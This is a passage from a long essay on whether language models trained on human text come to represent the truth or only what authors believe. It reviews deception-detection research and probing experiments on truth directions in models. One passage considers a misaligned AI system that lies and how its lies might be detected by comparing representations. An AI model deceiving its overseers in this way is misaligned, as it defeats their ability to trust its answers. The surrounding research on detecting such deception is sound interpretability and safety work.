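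These bits measure storage, not log loss. Training doesn't penalise storage directly, but a model has limited capacity, so it can use any space saved here for other predictions.

The objector can accept the shared picture but deny that it represents reality. The picture that takes the fewest bits to store is the one that needs the fewest corrections, which is the majority's. Suppose 40 of the 50 authors think Sydney is the capital of Australia, and each correction takes 10 bits. A shared picture with the right answer needs 40 corrections, or 400 bits, while one with the mistake needs 10, or 100 bits. If the only goal were to store these authors' opinions compactly, the shared picture would include popular errors.

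But the true answer is connected to many other texts. Reporters write about Parliament from Canberra, ambassadors have addresses there, and people who wrongly name Sydney as the capital still share those news stories. People who hold a popular error seldom work out what it implies, so they don't change the rest of what they write to match it. A model with the wrong capital would need extra corrections for these texts, and 30 corrections of 10 bits each would cancel the 300 bits it had saved. There are easily enough such texts for Australia's capital, but there may be too few for an obscure fact about gearboxes, in which case the shared picture could well contain the popular error.

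### Simulators of people, and the missing cookies

In December 2023, people argued both sides of this question in the comments on a post in which Farquhar and colleagues explained why they had come to doubt one method of finding a model's knowledge without labels. One commenter held that base models only simulate the human processes that produce text, so they have no secret knowledge of their own for such a method to find.

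The commenter used "human" to mean any process involving people, including the community that keeps revising a Wikipedia page and a fictional character as its author portrays it. On this view, the nearest thing to truth in a base model is the average of informed opinion. The commenter expected this average to appear about halfway through the model's layers, and adjustments for particular kinds of writer to appear in later layers. Further training to act as an assistant might produce something more like knowledge.

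Someone replied that a base model would benefit from recognising when a character makes false claims, because it could then predict more of them. The first commenter asked what "false" meant. They said a model could certainly recognise claims that contradict the average opinion, but they couldn't see how it would find out when the average opinion is wrong, since it has only its training text and whatever it can infer from that.

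A longer reply used a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten them all. The children go into the kitchen, and the model has to continue the story. Every child expects cookies, but a good predictor will have them find none. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, did this and had the children wonder where the cookies had gone.

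The writer of this reply thought a model could in principle learn a separate idea of reality for every kind of story, but that one reality with small deviations would be simpler and predict better. Even fantasy stories change only a few rules; fire, for example, usually still burns.

The children are in the same position as the mistaken seller, and finding no cookies corresponds to the breakdown. The story is a good argument that a predictor must do more than average the opinions of the people it reads about. It is less effective against the stronger form of the objection, because the father knows what happened to the cookies, and so does whoever wrote the story. A model could therefore predict the ending from what the narrator believes. This is always possible in fiction, because the author decides the facts of the story.

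GPT-4's answer also leaves the question open, because a model could produce the right ending with either kind of representation, and GPT-4 had also been trained as an assistant. Researchers can learn more by checking whether a model stores the children's belief separately from the state of the kitchen.

The first commenter then conceded that "averaged" had been the wrong word. A large enough model could discover something no human had, if the training text contained enough evidence for it and it was useful for prediction. The commenter still doubted that a model would store truths in a way that is easy to tell apart from common beliefs in areas like Catholic theology or vampire lore. A model needs the rule that vampires avoid sunlight as much as it needs the rule that gearboxes need oil, and it uses each in the contexts where it applies. But gearbox oil comes up in invoices, accident reports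 and novels, while vampires appear mostly in fiction. The commenter thought that, with luck, facts that apply almost everywhere might sit in different layers from facts that depend on context.

### Truth as a means to predicting words

Some critics of language models object more broadly that truth plays no role at all in a system that only predicts words. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without any reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argues that a base model doesn't make judgements, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true. He grants that it contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

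The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann answer these critics in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. They accept that the model's output is only a prediction about words, but argue that the model might still track the truth because doing so could help it predict them. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns but needs beliefs about companies to make money.

Decision theory makes the same point more exact. An ideal agent chooses actions by combining a probability function representing its beliefs with a utility function representing what it wants. Although it cares only about utility, it needs the probabilities to choose well.

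This is a good reply to Bender and Shanahan, but it doesn't answer the screening-off objection. If the investor's returns depend on how companies perform, she needs the facts about them. But if she plans to sell her shares next week, her returns depend on what other investors will believe by then. She would still read the companies' accounts, because bad results tend to come out, but a fraud that nobody will uncover before she sells won't affect her returns. A language model is more like the investor who sells next week, because its loss depends on what people write.

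Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that a language model must have accurate beliefs. They describe settings where accuracy helps little, including some where an agent can gain from misperceiving what is at stake. They also cite models from the philosophy of biology in which an agent does best with a fixed response and gains nothing by learning about its surroundings.

Predicting the dealer who writes "Runs like new" on every listing is one such case. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

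They also explain why this question is hard to answer by looking inside a model. One approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements that people have labelled true or false. People can label only statements they are sure of, and these are mostly also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed", or just "believed by most people", instead of truth would classify nearly all of them correctly.

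The other approach searches without labels for something that obeys the laws of probability, as beliefs should. But for any statement, the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. The same is true of properties other than common belief, so consistency can rule out some candidates but doesn't single out truth.

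### Facts that no author knows

The last and hardest case is a fact that no author knows but that can still affect what people write. Suppose again that one year's gearbox castings are bad and every mechanic has missed it. Of the sellers whose cars have bad castings, 3 per cent mention that the gears slip, compared with 1 per cent of other sellers, and each of them thinks his own car is just getting old. If 30 of 1,000 advertisements for that year's cars mention slipping, the odds that the castings are bad are about 27,000 to 1, even if only one production year in twenty has bad castings.

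No seller has read all 1,000 advertisements, but a model may have trained on them. If it learns to expect 3 per cent of new advertisements for these cars to mention slipping, instead of 1 per cent, its loss falls by an average of about 0.02 bits per advertisement. The objector can say that the model has learned only how often sellers complain, which is a fact about sellers. A representation of the castings themselves becomes more useful when the castings also affect other kinds of text, such as a parts dealer's stock list, an engineer's report on a broken gear and, eventually, a recall notice.

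Burns expected much stronger models to do more than model authors' beliefs. He imagined training a model to predict news articles from their publication dates until it could also predict future articles very well. He thought such a model would, in an important sense, understand the world better than people do. People who write on Monday don't know Friday's news, so a model that could predict Friday's articles from Monday's would need more than the beliefs of Monday's authors.

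However, ordinary training creates this pressure only weakly, because the training text usually includes Friday's articles. The model can learn what happened on Friday from those articles, so working it out in advance helps only until it has trained on them.

Burns also proposed a way to tell a model's own view from its idea of what people think. On a question that only a very capable model could answer, the model's representation of human opinion should be close to 50/50, because people don't know, while its own view should be confident. He hoped there would be few candidate representations to check, because a model might regularly represent what is true and what a person would think is true, but would have little reason to represent what Bill Gates would think unless the text called for it.

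Burns's test works only where people know that they don't know the answer, but people are often confident about things they have got wrong. Every mechanic in the castings example would say that the gearbox outlasts the engine, so the representation of human opinion would be as confident as the model's own view, and the test would not separate them.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that separating a model's own knowledge from a simulated character's will remain a problem. It is harder still because a model may also simulate characters that aren't human. A very capable model might represent the conclusions of another very capable AI system that agrees with it about almost everything but is wrong on the question being asked. The model and the simulated system would both give confident answers to questions that no person could check.

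Burns considered one case like this, in which the other system is misaligned and lies. He suggested comparing the two sets of representations, because the liar has to keep track of its lies and so its representations should make it easier to predict where the two disagree. A sincerely mistaken system, like the seller who has never noticed his gearbox slipping, has no lies to keep track of, so the comparison would not reveal this difference.

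## How much of the truth shows in real deceptive writing

The 0.08 bits saved by knowing the gearbox's condition in the car market example depend on invented seller habits. Real liars may reveal more of the truth, or almost none. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this for decades, mostly in the hope of catching liars. Their results bear on the argument because a reader can detect a lie in a text only if lying changed the text.

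A reader might detect deception by style. If liars tend to give fewer details or sound more negative, someone who knows nothing about gearboxes could still pick out the dishonest car advertisement. A reader might also notice that the text conflicts with something he knows, such as a garage invoice that contradicts "Gearbox smooth". Only the second method needs the facts, or at least someone else's account of them. To measure how well either method works, researchers need texts whose truth they know from some source other than the wording.

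### How well people catch liars

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. They averaged 54 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than students when both groups judged the same statements.

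Most of the judges watched a video with sound. Those who read only a transcript did about as well, and those who watched without sound did worse. The few signs that helped were therefore available in the words.

Judges rarely had facts to check the statements against, so their 54 per cent accuracy mostly reflects what they could tell from style and general plausibility. Some judges saw or heard a speaker beforehand, which raised their accuracy from 52 to 56 per cent. This helped them learn how the speaker normally talks, but not what happened in the events in question.

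These results could be because people look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. *Cues to deception* (2003) combines 1,338 estimates for 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections, but many of the behaviours had little or no connection with lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the two explanations. According to Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, it concluded that people rely largely on valid signs and fail mainly because those signs are weak.

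### What software finds in the wording

Software can count features that a human judge would miss. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a meta-analysis of 79 language cues from 44 studies, found that liars showed more signs of mental effort and expressed more negative emotion, but the overall effect was small. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of a single such cue at 0.26 standard deviations. With a cut-off halfway between the average liar and the average truth-teller, that cue would classify Φ(0.26/2), or 55.2 per cent, of statements correctly, which is barely better than a person. Here Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve below a point.

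A classifier trained on examples can combine many cues. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 such classifiers, tested on 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent when half the statements are lies. Trained people who score a statement's content by hand reach about 70 per cent. Newer methods have added little accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues estimated 79.9 per cent for older statistical methods, 83.4 for smaller transformers and 78.7 for large language models prompted to give a verdict.

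These averages depend on how well researchers knew who was lying. Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used fully verifiable statements. Another 75 inferred the labels, sometimes from the impressions of human raters, and people are poor judges of lying. Classifiers were about five points less accurate on datasets they had not trained on, so some of what they had learned was specific to their training data.

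### Turning accuracy into bits

A lie detector's accuracy puts a number on how much lying changes a text. Let L stand for whether the author is lying and T for the text. Write H for the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, and put a bar before whatever the predictor is told. Then

H(T) − H(T | L) = H(L) − H(L | T).

The left side is how much the loss on the text falls if the predictor is told whether the author is lying. The right side is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about whether the author is lying. The two sides are always equal, and this quantity is called mutual information. The 0.08 bits from the car market were the same quantity, with the condition of the gearbox in place of L.

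When half the authors are lying, learning whether an author is lying provides 1 bit of information, so telling a predictor this can save at most 1 bit over a whole text. The table converts the accuracies above into bits, assuming that lies and truths are equally common and that each method recognises both equally well.

| Method | Accuracy | Information about lying, per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 54% | 0.005 bits |
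| One word cue | 55.2% | 0.008 bits |
| Content scored by hand | 70% | 0.12 bits |
| Average trained classifier | 74.4% | 0.18 bits |
| A perfect detector | 100% | 1 bit |

Over a 150-word statement, 0.18 bits is about a thousandth of a bit per word. These figures are minimums, because a better detector might find more. They also cover only *whether* the author is lying. Knowing *what* he is hiding could improve prediction more, but few of these studies contain anything that would show this.

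### Lies with no fact behind them

This is because in many of these datasets the liar isn't hiding anything specific. About 64 per cent of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed were about outright fabrication, and fake reviews were the most common material.

*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known collection of real and fake reviews. The researchers took 400 favourable reviews of Chicago hotels from a travel site and paid online workers to write 400 fake ones. Their best classifier was nearly 90 per cent accurate at telling them apart, while human judges did little better than chance. Genuine reviewers wrote more about the layout of the room and the bathroom, and the paid writers wrote more about things outside the hotel, such as their travelling companions.

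That classifier needed no facts about any hotel. It could detect the fake reviews because their writers hadn't stayed there. A bad bathroom couldn't affect a review by someone who had never been inside it, so a model would gain little on these texts by representing the real bathroom. The genuine and fake reviews also came from different people on different websites, which may explain some of the 90 per cent accuracy.

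Markowitz and Hancock (2014), in *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, avoided this problem by comparing texts by one person, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel. He had invented data for many of his papers, and investigators had worked out which ones. Markowitz and Hancock compared 24 fraudulent papers with 25 genuine ones. The fraudulent papers had more words about methods and certainty and fewer adjectives, and they used these differences to sort about 71 per cent of the papers correctly.

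When a scientist makes up the data for an experiment, there is often no true result for him to conceal. Stapel's fraudulent papers are therefore probably weaker evidence for the argument than they seem, even though they let us compare the style of a single author when he knew he was lying and when he wasn't. His invented results had to look plausible to other psychologists, so a model could predict them better by representing what psychologists expected. Whether the effect really existed would matter only to the extent that their expectations were right.

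Pfründer and colleagues tested how much of the signal lies in wording alone. They trained a classifier on about 4,500 true and invented accounts of personal experiences, and it was 78 per cent accurate on new ones. They then took accounts it had classified correctly and confidently, and asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to reword each one so that its classification would change. The people and the model each had up to ten attempts, could see the classifier's score after each one, and had to keep the meaning.

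The classifier accepted 91 per cent of the invented accounts as true after Llama 3.3 rewrote them, and 53 per cent after people did. Separate raters checked whether the rewrites still fitted a three-sentence summary of the original story, and the researchers dropped the human rewrites that fitted worst. The same invented story could therefore pass as true after a change of wording, which suggests that the classifier relied heavily on style. But a rewrite could fit the summary while adding or losing details. With ten scored attempts, an attacker could also find quirks in one classifier that have little to do with how people lie.

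Llama 3.3 made only 4 per cent of the true accounts look invented, while people managed 52 per cent. Although it had trained on vast amounts of human text, it usually did not produce the signs of invention on request. It may still represent those signs without being able to use them in this task.

### Arguing for something the writer doesn't believe

Velutharambath and colleagues, who define deception by what the author believes, came closer to the car seller's situation. They asked people to argue in writing for a given statement, whether or not they believed it, and counted an argument as deceptive if its author disagreed with the statement. Deceptive and honest writers had the same task and differed only in whether they believed the statement.

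The usual linguistic signs of deception had almost no relationship with the labels in this collection. Pretrained language models, large language models prompted for a verdict, and classifiers based on these signs all performed close to chance on it, although some did well on older datasets. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier success came from how researchers collected the texts.

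This result is awkward for the screening-off objection because the intent was always to persuade, and the author's belief made hardly any detectable difference. If real propagandists write the same way whether or not they believe their own side, a model can predict most of their text by representing only what they are arguing for.

### The feeling behind a false compliment

Concealed feelings may leave more of a trace. A blogger who writes as philosophybear tested this in 2026 on video statements from 80 people. Each person had described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. People who watched the videos correctly judged whether a statement was honest only 51.8 per cent of the time.

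The blogger ran transcripts through Ministral-3-8B, a base model, and recorded the activations in its middle layer. A probe trained on these activations correctly classified 238 of 318 statements (74.8 per cent) from people who were not in its training data. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 67.3 per cent, so the activations contained information that word frequencies did not.

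The probe needed separate training on praise and on criticism. When the blogger trained it on one and tested it on the other, it did significantly worse than chance. This seems to be because the activations reflect how warm a statement is. From warmest to coldest, the order was honest praise, false praise, false criticism, honest criticism. Lying makes praise colder and criticism warmer, so a probe trained on praise learns to associate coldness with lying, then labels honest criticism as false and false criticism as honest. The blogger concludes that the method detects the hidden feeling and is not a general lie detector.

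That is the clearest case here of a hidden state shaping the words meant to hide it, but it comes from a single unreviewed blog post about a small and unusually uniform set of statements. When the blogger ran the word-frequency method on a different dataset, in which people had embedded lies in longer accounts, it reached only 55 per cent. The speakers in the original experiment were also hiding their own feelings, which a belief-only predictor would represent too. The result therefore supports the view that models track what authors conceal, but it does not favour the fact-tracking predictor over the belief-only one.

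### Checking a story against the facts

*To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) uses a setting where the reader has some of the facts, which makes it possible to test whether outside knowledge helps. Its data come from 150 games of a 1950s American television show. In each game, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and the host read out a signed statement of facts about that person. Four judges then questioned the contestants and voted on who was real. The real contestant had to answer truthfully, but the two impostors could lie. All three shared the money for wrong votes, so even the real contestant had a reason to mislead the judges with evasive or half-true answers.

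Random guessing would pick the real contestant a third of the time. The judges, who could see and hear everyone, were right 41.3 per cent of the time. GPT-4, given the transcript and the statement of facts, scored 34.7 per cent. A classifier trained on word categories scored 34.0 per cent, so style barely helped identify the real contestant. That makes sense in a game where honest and dishonest contestants had the same goal.

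Hazra and Majumder improved on this by breaking the task into steps. GPT-4 first checked each answer against the statement of facts, then looked for ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths, and then used these notes to pick the real contestant. It was right in 59 of 150 games, or 39.3 per cent. Without the check against the facts, its accuracy fell to 34 per cent.

Taking out any of the other three checks lowered the score by a similar amount, to between 32 and 35 per cent, so this result is not proof that facts help. The sample is also small. Someone guessing at random would get 59 or more games right about 7 per cent of the time, so even the best score could be luck.

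The impostors could also make their answers fit the statement of facts, because the host read it aloud. They were easier to catch on details it left out. In a game about a Brazilian vet, GPT-4 flagged one contestant's answer that the cure for a common chicken disease was to break the chicken's neck. But the real vet couldn't say how to candle an egg, a basic test of what is inside it, so a wrong answer wasn't a reliable sign of an impostor. In another game, all four judges identified the right person because his Southern accent matched the statement of facts. GPT-4 couldn't use the accent because the transcript didn't record it.

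In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected 17,289 messages from such games and had each sender mark whether the message was meant to be truthful. The labels therefore record the sender's own intent, which no outside observer could supply. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players predicted the lies nearly as well as the human players did.

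The balance of power is a fact about the game that everyone can see on the board. It helps because it affects who could gain from a betrayal, but it doesn't reveal what a player is secretly planning. The recall notice in the car market helped in the same way, since news about gearboxes changed the estimate of what a seller believed.

### What weak signs leave to learn

Liars are much less common in ordinary writing than in these experiments, which further reduces the gain from style. Suppose 5 per cent of authors are lying and a detector is right about 74.4 per cent of both liars and honest authors. Out of 1,000 texts, it flags 37 of the 50 lies and 243 of the 950 honest texts. A flagged text has only a 13 per cent chance of being a lie, and the information about lying falls from 0.18 bits per text to about 0.035.

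A model may still learn a pattern that improves its predictions this slightly, because the improvement can recur across millions of training documents. But a model can learn to recognise fake reviews by how rarely they mention bathrooms without representing anything about the hotel. Even excellent detection from style would therefore be poor evidence that the model represents what a liar hides.

Knowing the facts helps more when the model has them from another source. If it has read the garage invoice, it can tell that "Gearbox smooth" is a lie or a serious mistake, and no stylistic cue is nearly as informative. The facts can also help the model use stylistic cues. When philosophybear let the probe compare two statements by the same speaker, one honest and one false, it picked out the lie in 87 per cent of pairs. Adding another pair from that speaker, with the lie already labelled, raised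 this to 94 per cent, a figure the blogger treats as provisional. To learn how a particular person writes when lying, a model needs some examples that it can tell are lies, and for most authors these will be statements it can check against other text. It can then apply what it learns to statements it can't check.

None of these studies measured how much knowing the hidden fact itself reduces log loss. Someone could measure this by scoring a base model on deceptive texts where the truth later came out, such as advertisements quoted in fraud cases, with and without the true account before each text. A control is needed because that account also reveals that the author is a liar. A third version could say that the advertisement was dishonest without saying what was wrong with the car. Any further reduction from naming the gearbox would show how much the lie depends on what it hides.

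## Small models trained from scratch on true and false authors

Researchers who study human deception rarely know everything the writer knew, so they can't say how much a hidden fact would help a model predict the text. Several groups have avoided this problem by deciding what is true in a small invented world, generating text from authors who stick to that truth to different degrees, and training a network only on that text. The text is much simpler than anything a person would write, and "true" means only what the researchers' program defines it to mean, which differs between experiments.

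### An encyclopedia with no facts

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia in which three types of authors each write a third of the articles. Type A authors believe one list of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and used them to train an LSTM with an internal state of 512 numbers. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time.

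Of the articles the trained network generated, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with a type B author and 36 per cent only with a type O author. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98 per cent of new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average state for type A articles, it wrote type A statements 89 per cent of the time, so the information about the author affected what the network wrote.

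The 98 per cent accuracy is probably as high as any reader could reach. Suppose the two lists are equally long and don't overlap, and each statement is one token. By chance, one type O author in 16 will take all of the first five statements from the same list, and nobody could tell that author from a type A or B author. A perfect reader would be right 97.9 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, knowing the type saves 1 bit on every statement by a type A or B author, because it rules out half the encyclopedia's statements.

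No statement in this encyclopedia is true or false. It has three sets of author beliefs (B) and no facts about the world (W), so the network succeeds by predicting from beliefs alone. Andreas makes a similar assumption about real text. In his general model, an author forms an intention from their beliefs and desires and writes to carry it out, so once belief and intent are known, the facts don't help predict the text. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a language model trained on people who disagree to have a belief of its own about any proposition. It still needs to work out which beliefs go together, because to continue a text by someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient, it has to predict what else such a person would believe.

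Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment on real text by authors who disagree, in which Radford and colleagues trained a larger LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to encode whether a review was favourable, and it classified film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting the unit very high or very low controlled whether the network wrote praise or criticism. The unit encodes the attitude the reviewer wants to express, so praise from a paid reviewer who had never used the product would presumably affect it in the same way as praise from a satisfied customer.

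### Arithmetic with two answers

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) included correct answers in the training data. They wanted to explain how a model could tell truth from falsehood without labels when no single author is right about everything. They hypothesised that reliable authors form a persona, which the model learns to recognise by features such as a formal style or agreement about certain facts.

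The training text consists of equations, each beginning with a token that names its author. Every operator has two possible meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one as the true meaning. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, an author who applies it to 3 and 2 writes either 5 or 1. Truthful authors use the true meaning 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and untruthful authors 0 to 20 per cent. The network was a four-layer transformer with internal vectors of 128 numbers.

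In the first experiment, two authors were truthful about every operator and two were untruthful about every operator. In a comparison version, each of the four was truthful about different operators, so there was no reliable group. The researchers trained a probe on half the operators to predict, just before the network answered, whether its answer would be true. They tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by memorising which author was right about which operator. The probe did better, and its results varied less between runs, when there was a reliable group.

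The second experiment tested whether the network could extend an author's record to a new operator. Three authors used all four operators in the training text, and four others, D to G, used only three. When two of the first three authors were truthful and one was untruthful, the network predicted true answers on the fourth operator from G, who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers from D, who had been untruthful. When the first three authors no longer fell into groups, the network predicted false answers even from G, because the author whose record was closest to G's was wrong about the fourth operator.

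Joshi and colleagues then checked whether the network computes the true answer, the false answer or both. They trained a separate probe to read each answer from the network's last layer, and tested both probes on equations with the operator that D to G had never used.

| Author | Probe for the true answer | Probe for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| D (untruthful) | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| E | 91.9% | 94.7% |
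| F | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| G (truthful) | 100% | 79.3% |

Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 45 to 48 per cent in the first case and about 25 per cent in the second. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the author. The true answer was available in the activations even when the network was predicting an untruthful author, as we would expect from the argument about liars.

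However, the network had no way to tell which answer was true. In the first experiment, the two groups were equally large and equally consistent, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the training text statistically the same. The network learned two systems of arithmetic and which authors used each. The researchers supplied the label "true" when they trained the probes. In the second experiment, the truthful authors were also the majority among those who used all four operators, but the majority's answers need not be true.

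These authors write what they believe the operators mean, whether or not they are right, so none of them is lying. An author who knew that an operator meant addition but deliberately wrote the results of subtraction would produce the same equations as one who believed it meant subtraction. Joshi and colleagues mention other ways the setup is simpler than most real text. Each text begins with a token for its author, the true and false answers are equally easy to compute, and reliable authors agree about everything.

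They also looked for the effect in Alpaca, a much larger language model already trained on ordinary text and then to follow instructions. TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which plausible but false answers are common. A probe applied only to the question predicted whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, with an F1 score of about 65 per cent (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Further training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers on 164 unrelated ones from 32 to 58 per cent, as judged by the researchers. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the share to 7 per cent. Training on ordinary question-and-answer collections produced no such rise.

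These results could mean that the model already distinguishes reliable from unreliable personas and training only pushes it towards one of them. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to answer "no" more often, which is frequently the right answer because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

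### What one bit about the author is worth

The arithmetic experiment gave its authors names, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removed names, style and every other clue, so a network could recognise an unreliable text only by checking it against what it had learned.

Each training example has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. They could stand for "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". In a share ρ of the examples, both attributes are right. In the others, the program picks both attributes at random. The hidden bit T is 1 when the attributes are right and 0 when they are random.

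The saving from knowing T is easy to derive. Suppose there are *n* possible attributes and the network has memorised the right one for every subject. A network that ignores T does best by giving the right second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* and each wrong one (1 − ρ)/*n*. When *n* is large, its loss is about −log₂ ρ bits on a true sequence and log₂ *n* − log₂ (1 − ρ) bits on a false one. A network that has T loses nothing on a true sequence and log₂ *n* bits on a false one. The difference is −log₂ ρ on true sequences and −log₂ (1 − ρ) on false ones. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives

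saving → −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ) as *n* grows.

H₂(ρ) is the binary entropy, which is the uncertainty about T. The mutual information formula for lie detection gives the same result. With very many possible attributes, the second attribute reveals T almost perfectly, so a predictor that learns T in advance avoids all the uncertainty about it.

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the sequences are true. When 99 per cent are true, it averages 0.08 bits, with 0.014 bits on each true sequence and 6.6 bits on each false one, where a network that ignores T confidently makes the wrong prediction.

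The facts help the network recognise a false sequence, because it can check whether the first attribute is correct. With 512 possible attributes, a random one is almost never correct, so a single check is nearly conclusive. The correct second attribute doesn't help the network predict a false sequence, because the false attribute is random. This is a simple version of Burns's idea that it is useful to represent whether the speaker is truthful.

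In this experiment, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. Because errors are spread over 512 options, this would hold even if only 10 per cent of sequences were true, since the right attribute would appear about 10 per cent of the time and each wrong one less than 0.2 per cent. If there were enough unreliable authors and they all made the same mistake, the network would store that mistake as the truth.

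### How one layer checks a statement

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed has a single layer. When it reaches the second subject, it adds together contributions from the tokens it has read. A subject contributes its stored attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute does the reverse, contributing the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself. The first two tokens together therefore contribute

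ζ = β₁ *u*(g(*x*)) − α₁ *e*(*x*) + α₂ *e*(g⁻¹(*y*)) − β₂ *u*(*y*).

Here g(*x*) is the correct attribute for *x*, and g⁻¹(*y*) is the subject whose correct attribute is *y*. The vectors *e* represent tokens as inputs, the vectors *u* represent them as predictions, and the four coefficients are positive.

Suppose all the coefficients are 1. After "capital of France, Paris", the sum is Paris minus Paris plus France minus France, which is zero. After "capital of France, Rome", the sum is Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome. Nothing cancels, so the vector's squared length is 4. For other coefficients, the squared length after a false statement is larger than after a true one by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

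The network then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length. After a true statement the vector is shorter, so rescaling enlarges the part that points to the stored answer for the second subject, and the network gives that answer a high probability. After a false statement the stored answer gets less weight, and the probabilities are more spread out. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a linear probe can separate true from false first attributes with normalisation but not without it. The direction that separates true from false statements is called a truth direction.

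The researchers then trained every part of a one-layer network with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and vectors of 256 numbers, on text in which 99 per cent of sequences were true. In the first of two learning phases, within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the network memorised the facts and predicted the true attribute on over 99 per cent of true sequences. It gave the true attribute just as high a probability on false sequences, which increased its loss.

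After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true sequences from false ones, and the network began to lower its confidence after a false first attribute. By then it had trained on almost a million sequences, of which fewer than 10,000 were false. Memorisation has to come first, because a network can't recognise a wrong attribute until it has stored the right one. The second phase came later when false sequences were rarer, and it still came when only one in 1,000 was false, but it never came when there were none.

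Ravfogel and colleagues got a similar result with small transformers of two to nine layers, trained on simple factual sentences from the CounterFact dataset. They trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network would use the same truth direction for different kinds of fact.

### The same pattern in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their hypothesis by having the language model Llama 3 8B complete CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones, which adds about 2.2 bits of loss. A linear classifier separated true sentences from false ones with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and last layers.

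The researchers then subtracted the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones and added three times the difference at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the right answer, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model predicts. It is less clear whether the direction represents truth in any deeper sense, since the model may only detect that the sentences clash with what it has stored. In the one-layer network, falsehood is only a clash with the stored answer.

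Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in a larger network, the language model Pythia-6.9B, using snapshots that its developer, EleutherAI, released from throughout training. They gave the snapshots groups of four statements in which the earlier ones were all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, and how well a probe could tell true contexts from false ones.

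| Training step | Correct completions | Probe score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two measures rose together, and the probe began improving before the model finished memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps encountering new facts. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it develops gradually over many layers. The one-layer mechanism is one way a truth direction can arise, but they don't claim that large models use it.

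### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

A network gains from inferring T only if one false statement makes another more likely. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. To support it, they used articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned. Of 71,274 events labelled as certain, 2.09 per cent were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected if the labels were independent.

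The labels, though, record how the text presents an event, not whether its claims are true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the collection in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event only from the text and to ignore outside knowledge. An event is labelled certain-false when the text presents it as definitely not having happened. An army's capture of a town is therefore certain-false if a reporter accurately writes that it didn't happen, and certain-true if a defence ministry falsely announces that it did.

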